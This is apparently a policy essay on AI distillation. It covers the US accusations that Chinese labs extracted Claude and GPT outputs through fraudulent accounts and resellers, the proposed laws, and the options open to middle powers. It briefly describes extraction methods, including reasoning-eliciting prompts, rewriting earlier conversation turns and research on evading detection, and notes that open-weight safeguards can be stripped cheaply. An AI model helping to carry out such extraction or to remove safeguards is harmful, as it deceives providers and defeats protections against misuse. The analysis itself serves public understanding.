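A leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. It has to find out which abilities can be trained, write the tasks and graders, and pay for many failed attempts before any succeed. A follower that distils learns from the finished model without paying for those failures, and it knows before spending anything that the ability can be trained.

The follower still has to pay for the rest of training, including pre-training a good base model. It also needs reinforcement learning, which works on the student's own attempts, and a teacher may produce attempts that the student would almost never make. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the computing in this stage, according to Interconnects. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, likewise says that distillation cannot reproduce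 a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

How much time distillation saves is disputed. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that without it China's lag of three to six months could almost double, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by someone at the American company Zyphra, says the effect is oversold. On this account, distilled data mostly gives reinforcement learning a starting point, and the hard part is building varied tasks and reliable graders. American companies get their own starting data by paying experts, which Chinese companies could also do at greater expense. Zyphra distils too, so its staff have a reason to play the practice down.

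DeepSeek's own experiments support the sceptics, at least for large models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the company's 671-billion-parameter base and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. It scored 77.9 on AIME 2024, against 79.8 for the finished R1, and 50.0 on a programming test, against R1's 65.9. Its base model, however, had been trained on web data that included those stray OpenAI answers. The poor performance of the 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher is evidence against the sceptics. Distillation therefore seems most valuable to developers of small models, which includes most of the national programmes. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

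### Whether a student can pass its teacher

According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, Zhang also said that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the frontier. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

In pure imitation, the first term of the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that improved on them would be penalised. But developers seldom rely on pure imitation. They discard the teacher's failures, so a student can learn from solutions that are better than the teacher's average. They also combine teachers. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition models into one, which classified 60.8 per cent of sound frames correctly. The ten models achieved 61.1 per cent by pooling their predictions, while a single model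 trained in the usual way achieved 58.9 per cent.

Further reinforcement learning removes the ceiling. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, built this way from the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 72.6 to 79.7, level with R1's 79.8. AIME is a narrow test of mathematics, and R1 remained the broader model. In a commercial example from Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic.

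So a student can surpass a given teacher, but surpassing the frontier is harder because the leading companies keep improving their models while the follower collects data and trains. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed to Kimi K3's training. Leading companies may also hold back models stronger than the ones they sell. Once a student has surpassed every model it can learn from, its developer has to find new abilities by trial and error, at the same cost as the leader. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going further would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power.

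Most middle powers would be content to follow closely behind the leaders, and they may not need Claude or GPT as a teacher to do so. Lambert points out that the best open-weight models are now strong and may be easier to distil from. A government that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips could read the model's full output probabilities and train a student model on them, as in the original method of distillation. Moonshot could not cut off access, although its licence might restrict how the government used the student model.

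## The dispute over distillation and the laws proposed

The dispute over distillation concerns developers who train models on answers from Claude, GPT or Gemini, although the owners' terms forbid it. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Members of Congress drafted penalties for such companies, but the main bill's wording could also apply to a developer in Seoul, Bengaluru or Paris.

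### What the American companies allege

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

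Anthropic attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 training set had more than five times as many samples as that, so unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, Claude can't have been DeepSeek's main teacher model. But some of DeepSeek's requests were especially useful for training. They asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, or to grade answers against a rubric, which developers need for reinforcement learning.

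To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and the metadata attached to requests. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That is weaker evidence, since any heavy user might switch to a better model. The metadata would be far more convincing, but Anthropic did not publish it. The post contains one sample prompt, which Anthropic describes as an approximation.

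OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google disclosed extraction attempts against its models around the same time. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the public debate in the spring relied on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that these disclosures did not show how much any one Chinese lab depended on distillation.

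### What the US government added

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on 8 September. The table compares the advisory's allegations, as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, with Anthropic's February counts.

| Company | Alleged by the US agencies | Exchanges counted by Anthropic in February |
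|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | none given |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and reinforcement learning data | 13 million |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 | none given |
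| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | none given |

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the company's spending on distilled data. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. It is unclear how much the agencies found out for themselves and how much the American companies told them.

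The best independent evidence comes from Chinese publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for an investigation published by The Straits Times in November. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and training an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

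These papers prove that Chinese developers have openly trained on American models' answers. They do not prove the accusation that developers also did so covertly, and they describe thousands of examples, whereas the accusation involves millions of exchanges. The Jamestown Foundation found stronger evidence of covert distillation in published Chinese research on avoiding detection, much of it by people linked to the military and the defence industry, but this research does not show that any particular company used these methods.

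### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand.

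Users had already posted a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this statistically and found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its replies, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. His test is one of the few checks an outsider has made on a finished model, and it suggests that K3 learned from a lot of Claude's text. It can't show whether Moonshot collected that text through fake accounts or scraped it from the web, or which version of Claude wrote it.

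The timeline casts doubt on the claim about Fable in particular. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough. Lambert doubts the claim for the same reason. The June cut-off left even less time, because Fable 5 came back online only 15 days before Moonshot presented K3. Moonshot could have gathered some data in that time and used it late in post-training, but Fable is unlikely to explain most of what K3 can do. Moonshot is more likely to have used outputs from an older Claude model.

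*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no published evidence of the alleged theft and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. Moonshot had not answered Kratsios when NDTV reported his claims, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. Their silence proves nothing either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to keep quiet.

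The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's first accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's development. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, Reuters reported, citing an American official. They made no firm commitment. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models, and that some developers had asked their regulator what counts as ordinary use of a foreign model.

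### Is it theft?

The simplest complaint is that the distillers broke a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Breaking these terms usually entitles the company to close the account or sue for damages, but isn't a crime in itself. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. A developer who finds Claude's answers on a public web page never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

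Fake accounts are harder to excuse, because someone who lies about their identity to get a service the seller refuses to sell them has deceived the seller, whatever one thinks of the clause about competitors. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this deception is the strongest part of its case.

Distillers pay for tokens, either to the developer or through a reseller, but not for the research behind the answers. Anthropic says it has lost several trillion tokens of paid traffic because of its new defences, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The word "theft" implies that the distillers took something without paying, which is true only of the research.

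Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's answers. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. Trade secret law may help the companies more when a distiller uses deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that the model's owner hides.

The American companies that accuse others of distillation pre-trained their own models on books and web pages without the authors' consent, which they defend as fair use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. It is hard to argue that a model may learn from a novelist without permission but not from another model's paid answers. The contract and the false identities do distinguish the two cases, but the supposed wrong of learning from someone else's output is common to both.

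American developers also routinely use other companies' models to clean and rewrite training data. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation consists of this kind of work, which he considers rather benign. If it counts as the same offence as covert extraction, a great many developers are guilty. People often point to American firms' use of Chinese models as well, but the example in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* is a poor parallel. Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool Cursor on a base model from Moonshot, which had published the weights for others to build on.

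### Safeguards and chip controls

Anthropic warns that a student model is unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Its main example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Z.ai drew on American models for GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, which US government testers rated the highest of any open-weight model, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

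But the danger comes mostly from publishing the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote in a joint report on 20 November that anyone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. That would be true even if Z.ai had trained it without any answers from American models. Distillation matters to the extent that it brings such a model out some months earlier, since people repairing software may need that time.

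Supporters of new laws also argue that distillation defeats chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an American lobbying group, calls it a loophole that lets China copy closed models instead of training its own. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends in significant part on distillation and so does not show that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. Distillation can be a loophole even if it needs those chips, but the more it needs, the less it helps China get around the controls.

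The main disagreement is over how far the Chinese companies would have got without distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, data and model design. The joint House report also found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models, so distillation is not the only source of that data.

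There may soon be better evidence. On 12 October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the volume of reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company says it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. If the American official is correct, Chinese models should fall behind over the next year, provided that the figure is right and other companies adopt similar defences. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three weeks after Anthropic's report, which is too soon to judge the effect.

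The chip argument gives Washington a much stronger reason to act than it gives India or France. A government that wants to stop relying on American models has no obvious duty to preserve America's lead in them.

### The House bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the main bill, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would give the Secretary of State 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had sold those attackers fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish the attackers' names. A committee of US agencies would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending them American technology. The president could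 also freeze their assets and bar Americans from dealing with them.

The compulsory vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment. Companies that had already distilled American models could still face sanctions, but they would have a reason to stop. Just Security's analysis also notes that the word "may" in the sanctions clause leaves the president room to bargain.

The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Its most likely route is the annual defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reported that lawmakers hoped to finish the defence bill by the end of 2026, but the provisions then under discussion were about chips.

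### Executive action, and China's answer

On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, Kratsios promised in a White House memorandum to share intelligence with American companies, help them agree on defences and "explore a range of measures" against the distillers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argued that abilities gained by distillation might not last as detection improved. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

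After K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, writing on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Four days later the state-run China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Beijing has since gained a possible means of retaliation, because its proposed licensing of model exports, described earlier, would let it withhold new Chinese weights from American companies such as Anysphere that build on them.

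Neither government has carried out its threat. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation by 15 October. Z.ai is on the list for other reasons and still released GLM-5.3, so listing might achieve less than its supporters hope. Listing would also be costly for American cloud companies, which would have to screen their customers, and for American firms whose products use Chinese models.

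In practice, the companies have done most of the work against distillation. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exchanged information on distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They limit what they exchange because they are unsure how much cooperation between competitors antitrust law allows. Just Security's analysis recommends a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2014.

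Anthropic's defences now include a filter for suspicious requests and a rule that stops customers from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude returns no answer. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that measures like these could reduce the need for government intervention.

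### Where this leaves the middle powers

The companies named by Anthropic in February, the State Department in April and the three agencies in September are all Chinese. In his memorandum, Kratsios blamed foreign entities "principally" based in China, which does not exclude entities based elsewhere. The best-known disputes over middle-power models, involving Upstage and Naver, were about copied weights. Distillation would be much harder for outsiders to detect than copied weights.

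Legal exposure depends on the choice of teacher. The table compares four kinds.

| Teacher | Training another model on its answers | Proposed US measure that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude or GPT through an API | Restricted or forbidden for competing models | H.R. 8283 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, open weights | Allowed under the Apache 2.0 licence | Neither |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, open weights | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Neither |
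| DeepSeek-R1, open weights | Allowed under the MIT licence | Defence bill's limits on "derivative models" |

H.R. 8283 is broader than its supporters' speeches suggest. As introduced, it defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person, in any country, who carries out a model extraction attack. Breaking terms that specifically prohibit using a model's answers to train another model counts as an attack, even if no fake accounts are involved. Officials may infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing, their concentration on one ability, or the coordinated use of several accounts. A team that used Claude to write 50,000 legal exercises in Hindi shortly before launching an Indian model would fit that description fairly well, and would be safe only if Anthropic had given permission.

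An Entity List designation would do far more damage to such a team than to Z.ai, because the national programmes depend on Nvidia's chips. The bill would not require Washington to list an ally's team, and Washington would probably hesitate to do so over the team's use of an API, but Lutnick made no exception for allies in June.

Sanctions on a Chinese company could also indirectly affect a national project. If Washington froze Alibaba's or Moonshot's assets, American investors and cloud providers would have to decide whether they could keep working with foreign firms that sell those companies' models. One such firm is Sarvam, which has Nvidia as a shareholder.

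A developer can avoid H.R. 8283 by distilling Kimi or DeepSeek, but Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill could then apply to its model. According to Zhou, that section would keep the Pentagon from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers, as well as models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. A South Korean or British model distilled from a Chinese one could therefore be useless to any defence company that sells to the United States. Distilling GPT-OSS-120B would avoid both measures, but OpenAI released it in 2025 and much stronger open-weight models now exist.

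The companies' defences already affect ordinary users. Anthropic puts its filter's error rate below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones. In September the three US agencies suggested that developers also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. A public research team that generates test questions in bulk could be mistaken for a distiller, and it would have no way of knowing that the answers it received had become worse.

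A national developer can protect itself against a charge of distillation by recording which model generated each part of its training data, and under what licence. Training logs like Upstage's would not be enough.

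## The case for and against a national frontier model

None of the programmes in South Korea, India, Britain or the EU has the money to reach the frontier, and distillation can only bring them close to models that already exist. Some analysts conclude that middle powers should spend far more, while others conclude that they should stop trying to compete on models.

### The argument

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote the most demanding version of the case for building just after the June cut-off. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues in effect from four premises:

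1. Frontier models give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Weaker models, including open-weight ones, are no substitute.
3. A middle power cannot rely on access to foreign frontier models.
4. A middle power, alone or with others, can build a frontier model in time.

The argument concludes that the country should build its own frontier model. Leicht says that nobody contests the logic, and that sceptics like him dispute the premises. But the logic also has a gap, because the country might get the same protection more cheaply by using a treaty or threats to make its access to foreign models reliable.

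In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (2025), he had earlier advised middle powers against building models, and in *Import Imperatives* he had recommended combining domestic models below the frontier with a variety of import deals. He expects some readers to take *The Moonshot* as a plan and others to take it as proof that the plan is hopeless.

### How much the frontier matters

The advantage would be greatest if AI did most AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that the best models would then improve fastest, so the leader's advantage could only grow. Leicht described a slower version of this on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 19 June. He said a country whose firms have the better model a few months early can patent new materials first, test products sooner and feed the results back into the next round of research.

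He conceded that a few months matter little when a new product takes two years to leave the factory. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most uses, from healthcare to shipping, if organisations work them into their daily business, though it excepts certain military uses. *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that countries need frontier models only for national security and in markets where a small lead compounds. That seems about right. Hacking is the clearest current example of that need, since an attacker with a better model can find flaws that the defender's model misses.

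The interviewer, Tom Reed, asked why any of this would be a catastrophe for France or England, which already live with a much stronger United States. Leicht answered that Europeans might well get richer, but he worried that the gap in power would grow until they could no longer refuse American demands, for instance over land or military bases. The first premise therefore matters more to a government that fears Washington than to one that mainly fears Beijing. It is also a forecast, because a lead of a few months has not yet given any country that kind of power.

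### Open models as a substitute

The measured gap is three to four months on general benchmarks and somewhat longer in hacking, and it has not clearly widened. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a written summary of the interview, reports that Leicht expects it to grow. He argues that followers learn by observing frontier models and distilling from them, and that access restrictions will hide more of the frontier from them. Anthropic's October defences against distillation and Beijing's proposed export licences could both widen the gap, but neither has measurably done so yet.

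*Against Comparative Advantage* gives other reasons not to count on open models. Companies that spend billions on a model have to recover the money, so they will eventually stop giving it away. American companies will not publish models that compete with the ones they sell. Chinese models could contain backdoors, a risk that is least acceptable to a middle power in the uses where frontier capability matters most.

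The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers Global Standing* takes the opposite view. Its lead author, Guy Ward-Jackson, calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" and open source their most powerful lever.

A model four months behind the frontier, such as Kimi, is good enough for most civilian work. National models such as South Korea's are weaker than Kimi, so a government can prefer its own model for security reasons, but not because Kimi is too far behind.

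### How far to trust American access

The June cut-off was minor as an interruption of service. Foreign businesses lost access to the best Claude model for 18 days but could still use the next best.

The episode looks worse as a sign of how Washington treats its allies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, point out that Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks earlier. Leicht thinks American officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, allies would find it much harder to bargain than if Washington had wanted something from them.

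In the interview, a week into the cut-off, Leicht nevertheless called the cut-off "a red herring". Nobody could use Fable, he said, so Americans had gained no advantage over foreigners. That stopped being true of Mythos a week later, when Commerce restored it to selected American organisations first. He argued more convincingly that a government that lets every American firm use a model can't think it very dangerous, and so has weak security grounds for refusing it to allied firms.

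Reed also cited a Wired report about SK Telecom, one of the companies in South Korea's national contest. According to the report, the order came partly because Anthropic had given SK Telecom access to Mythos and officials alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. If that is correct, a whole country can lose access because of one company's business links.

Washington can also use access as a reward. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. Access can also be partial, for example with smaller token budgets or slower service.

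Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* reports that the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain declaration, in late June, after France had initially opposed it. European governments did not respond to that month's events by breaking away from the United States.

Access to American models will probably continue most of the time but may stop without warning. That risk justifies a fallback for weeks or months, which an open-weight model on local servers can provide. A government has reason to build its own frontier model only if it expects to lose access for years, and the evidence does not support that expectation.

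### Building one in time

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a serious attempt would cost something like $500 billion over four years and need about three million Blackwell-class chips. Both figures are guesses, but they are consistent with each other. At the $3 to $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, running three million chips for four years would cost $315 billion to $526 billion. A real project would receive many of the chips late in that period and would also have to pay for staff and data.

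This is about 140 times the budget of South Korea's new frontier programme. The chips would have more than twelve times the combined speed of the EU's seven gigafactories at their minimum full size. Together, the chips would draw 6 gigawatts, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

The price also rises by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay, by Leicht's estimate, which would make it $600 billion by December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed more than that to computing capacity, although their commitments also cover serving customers. They can pay out of revenue and private investment, whereas a coalition of governments would have to pay mostly out of public debt, for a model with no assured market. Leicht compares such a model to a warplane, which nobody expects to earn its money back.

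In his view, no government could afford this alone, so a coalition would have to commit the money irrevocably on the first day and give it to a private company that works like an existing frontier developer. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about pooling, arguing that the computing capacity European and other mid-sized economies have, plan or could soon obtain would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. But it concedes that they would probably need significantly more investment to keep up afterwards. Keeping up is the larger part of the problem, because the leaders replace their models every few months.

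Distillation would not reduce the cost by much. Leicht distinguishes two kinds of "fast follower". One does all its own research and finishes four months behind the leader, which costs almost as much as leading. The other copies what it can see at the frontier, which costs far less but works only while the frontier stays visible. A government that builds its own model because it expects to be shut out can't plan on copying.

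Such a project would also need American help to begin, including export licences for chips and access to coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Leicht says these agents now do much of the work inside frontier companies, and the best are American. Researchers without them would work more slowly while their rivals used better versions in-house. He also expects Washington to retaliate in unrelated areas, for example by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence with Europe.

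He suggests two ways the coalition could get the chips. Washington may not take the project seriously until the chips are running, or the coalition could threaten to withhold the Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory that Nvidia depends on. But a coalition strong enough to force Washington to license three million chips could probably force it to guarantee access to American models instead, which would cost far less.

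The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests pursuing a different technical approach, such as AI for robots, much as the EU's new joint laboratory plans to do. This might succeed eventually, but it offers no protection in the meantime.

Leicht does not expect any coalition to try to build a frontier model. He would support an attempt if politicians really wanted one and the US either blocked the access agreements he prefers or stopped exporting chips even to allied data centres.

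### Cheaper ways to the same end

Leicht proposes an agreement in which a country gets a large data centre built quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years, and offers the capacity to an American developer. In return, the developer promises to sell that country whatever it sells in the United States. Leicht would have the country sign with the company rather than the US government, because the government can bring other disputes into the deal. He says a technology deal between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought up food safety standards.

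As of June, he knew of no data-centre deal that included such a promise. A promise would not have helped legally on 12 June anyway, because an American company must obey an export order whatever it has promised abroad. The benefit is political, because a developer that depends on data centres in Norway or Australia has a reason to lobby for those countries' exemption.

Chatham House describes a broader bargain, in which a country commits itself entirely to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that allies can ask for a lot because the United States needs their help to beat China. But this bargain is the most dependent arrangement, and a country that has given up its alternatives has little to bargain with when the terms change.

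A chokepoint gives a country something to withhold, but Europe's best one, ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, has so far disappointed. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, says it gave the Netherlands "almost no real-world leverage" in negotiations over export controls. The United States could push back through security, finance and trade. *Against Comparative Advantage* concludes that a chokepoint helps only a country that can endure such pressure.

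The reply therefore proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints, such as Dutch machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and bargain together for model access. Washington could draw members away one at a time, as it could with Leicht's coalition. But the members would not have to spend $500 billion before learning whether their coalition holds, and if it does, they could build a model together later. This is a strong answer to *The Moonshot* because it tests the politics, the hardest part of the plan, at a small fraction of the cost.

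Most critics of national models recommend adoption, which means using existing models throughout the economy. *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes adoption as the race still open to middle powers. A Bloomberg column published in Mint in 2025 argues that the countries that gained most from past technologies were often the ones that used them best without having invented them.

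The column's example is Egune AI, a Mongolian company that built its own model because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian badly. The newest version of the model has 70 billion parameters and, according to the company's founder, understands Mongolian culture like a local. Egune had about 20,000 daily users when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. A small country can get good service in its own language this way, but not a competitor to OpenAI.

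A government that takes this route has more to lose from a cut-off than one whose economy hardly uses AI, so it has a greater need for a fallback.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How well each strategy works depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of Carnegie focus on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones. They combine these two variables into four scenarios, called Adopt for Advantage, Chokepoint World, Tiered Access and Transform or Die. They find chokepoints valuable in almost every future.

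Their variables also allow a simple calculation, though not one that Carnegie makes. Suppose the frontier gains *g* points a year on some index, the best open model trails it by *D* points, and a national model trails it by *L* years. The national model is then *gL* points behind, and beats the open one only if

$$L < \frac{D}{g}$$

On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 174 in November 2026, or 19 points a year. Open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points in early 2026. At that growth rate and gap, a national model has to be less than five months behind the frontier to be better than an open model that can be downloaded for free. A national model a year behind the frontier would score 11 points lower than the open model.

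The table applies the formula to four illustrative cases. Fast progress is 20 points a year and slow progress is 5. A large premium is 25 points and a small one is 4. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above and does not come from Carnegie.

| Progress and premium | Longest lag at which a national model beats open ones | A model one year behind, against the best open one | Best strategy |
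|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, large | 15 months | 5 points better | Chokepoint |
| Fast, small | 2.4 months | 16 points worse | Adoption |
| Slow, large | 5 years | 20 points better | National model or access agreement |
| Slow, small | 10 months | 1 point worse | Adoption |

**Fast progress with a large premium** is Carnegie's Chokepoint World. A few companies build systems that are hard to copy and learn to prevent distillation, while the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models. A national model a year behind would beat the open models but trail the frontier by 20 points, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and the flagships of late 2026. It might fall more than a year behind, since whatever held back Chinese developers would hold back a national team too. A chokepoint is most valuable in this scenario because a country may be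 able to use it to get access to frontier models. If that fails, only a project on the scale of Leicht's would give the country a frontier model.

**Fast progress with a small premium** is the scenario closest to the present. Open models follow the leaders within months, so a national model is likely to be out of date when it appears. Countries do best if their ministries and firms can switch models quickly. They gain little from an access agreement because they can always download a model that is nearly as good.

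**Slow progress with a large premium** could follow if each further gain became so expensive that few companies could pay for it and nobody gave the results away. Starting late would be a small disadvantage, and a model would stay useful for years. *Against Comparative Advantage* compares national models to South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, and the US Export-Import Bank declined to lend to the new steelmaker POSCO. By 1985 POSCO's costs were lower than those of Japan's Nippon Steel. The comparison suits this scenario far better than the present one, since a steel mill does not become obsolete in ten months, as a model now can. An access agreement might still cost less than building a model, though a country with a decent model of its own could negotiate better terms.

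**Slow progress with a small premium** would make AI an ordinary commodity. Nobody would need an agreement to get it, and the gains would go to whoever used it best. A national model would be about as good as the free ones, so a government would build one only to serve a neglected language or to train engineers.

### Ten billion dollars

A country with $10 billion to spend over four years could build a model that is one year behind the frontier, buy chips to run open models, or buy a stake in a chokepoint in the AI supply chain.

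Building the model costs $2.5 billion a year. If the developers spend half of that renting chips at $4 an hour each, they can run about 36,000 chips all year, more than three times as many as Sarvam plans for its cluster. That may be enough to stay a year behind the frontier, though no middle power has yet shown that it can. If the funding stops, the model falls another year behind each year.

Buying the chips costs more at the start. If each Blackwell costs $50,000, including its share of the server, network and building, $8 billion buys 160,000 and leaves $2 billion for electricity and staff. A copy of Kimi K3 fits comfortably on 24 such chips, so the country could run more than 6,000 copies. If each produced 5,000 tokens a second, together they would produce nearly 3 trillion a day at full load, on the order of what Sarvam's chief executive thinks all of India uses.

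The chokepoint is the hardest to buy. ASML is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so $10 billion would buy at most a few per cent of its shares and no say over its exports, which governments license. The money could instead buy control of a smaller supplier or help pay for a memory plant. Creating a new chokepoint takes decades. Carnegie cites Taiwan, which began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

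| Progress and premium | Model a year behind | Chips for open models | Stake in a chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, large | Useful fallback, far below the frontier | Basic services on weaker models | Best, if the country can withstand US pressure |
| Fast, small | Worse than free models | Best | Little need for leverage |
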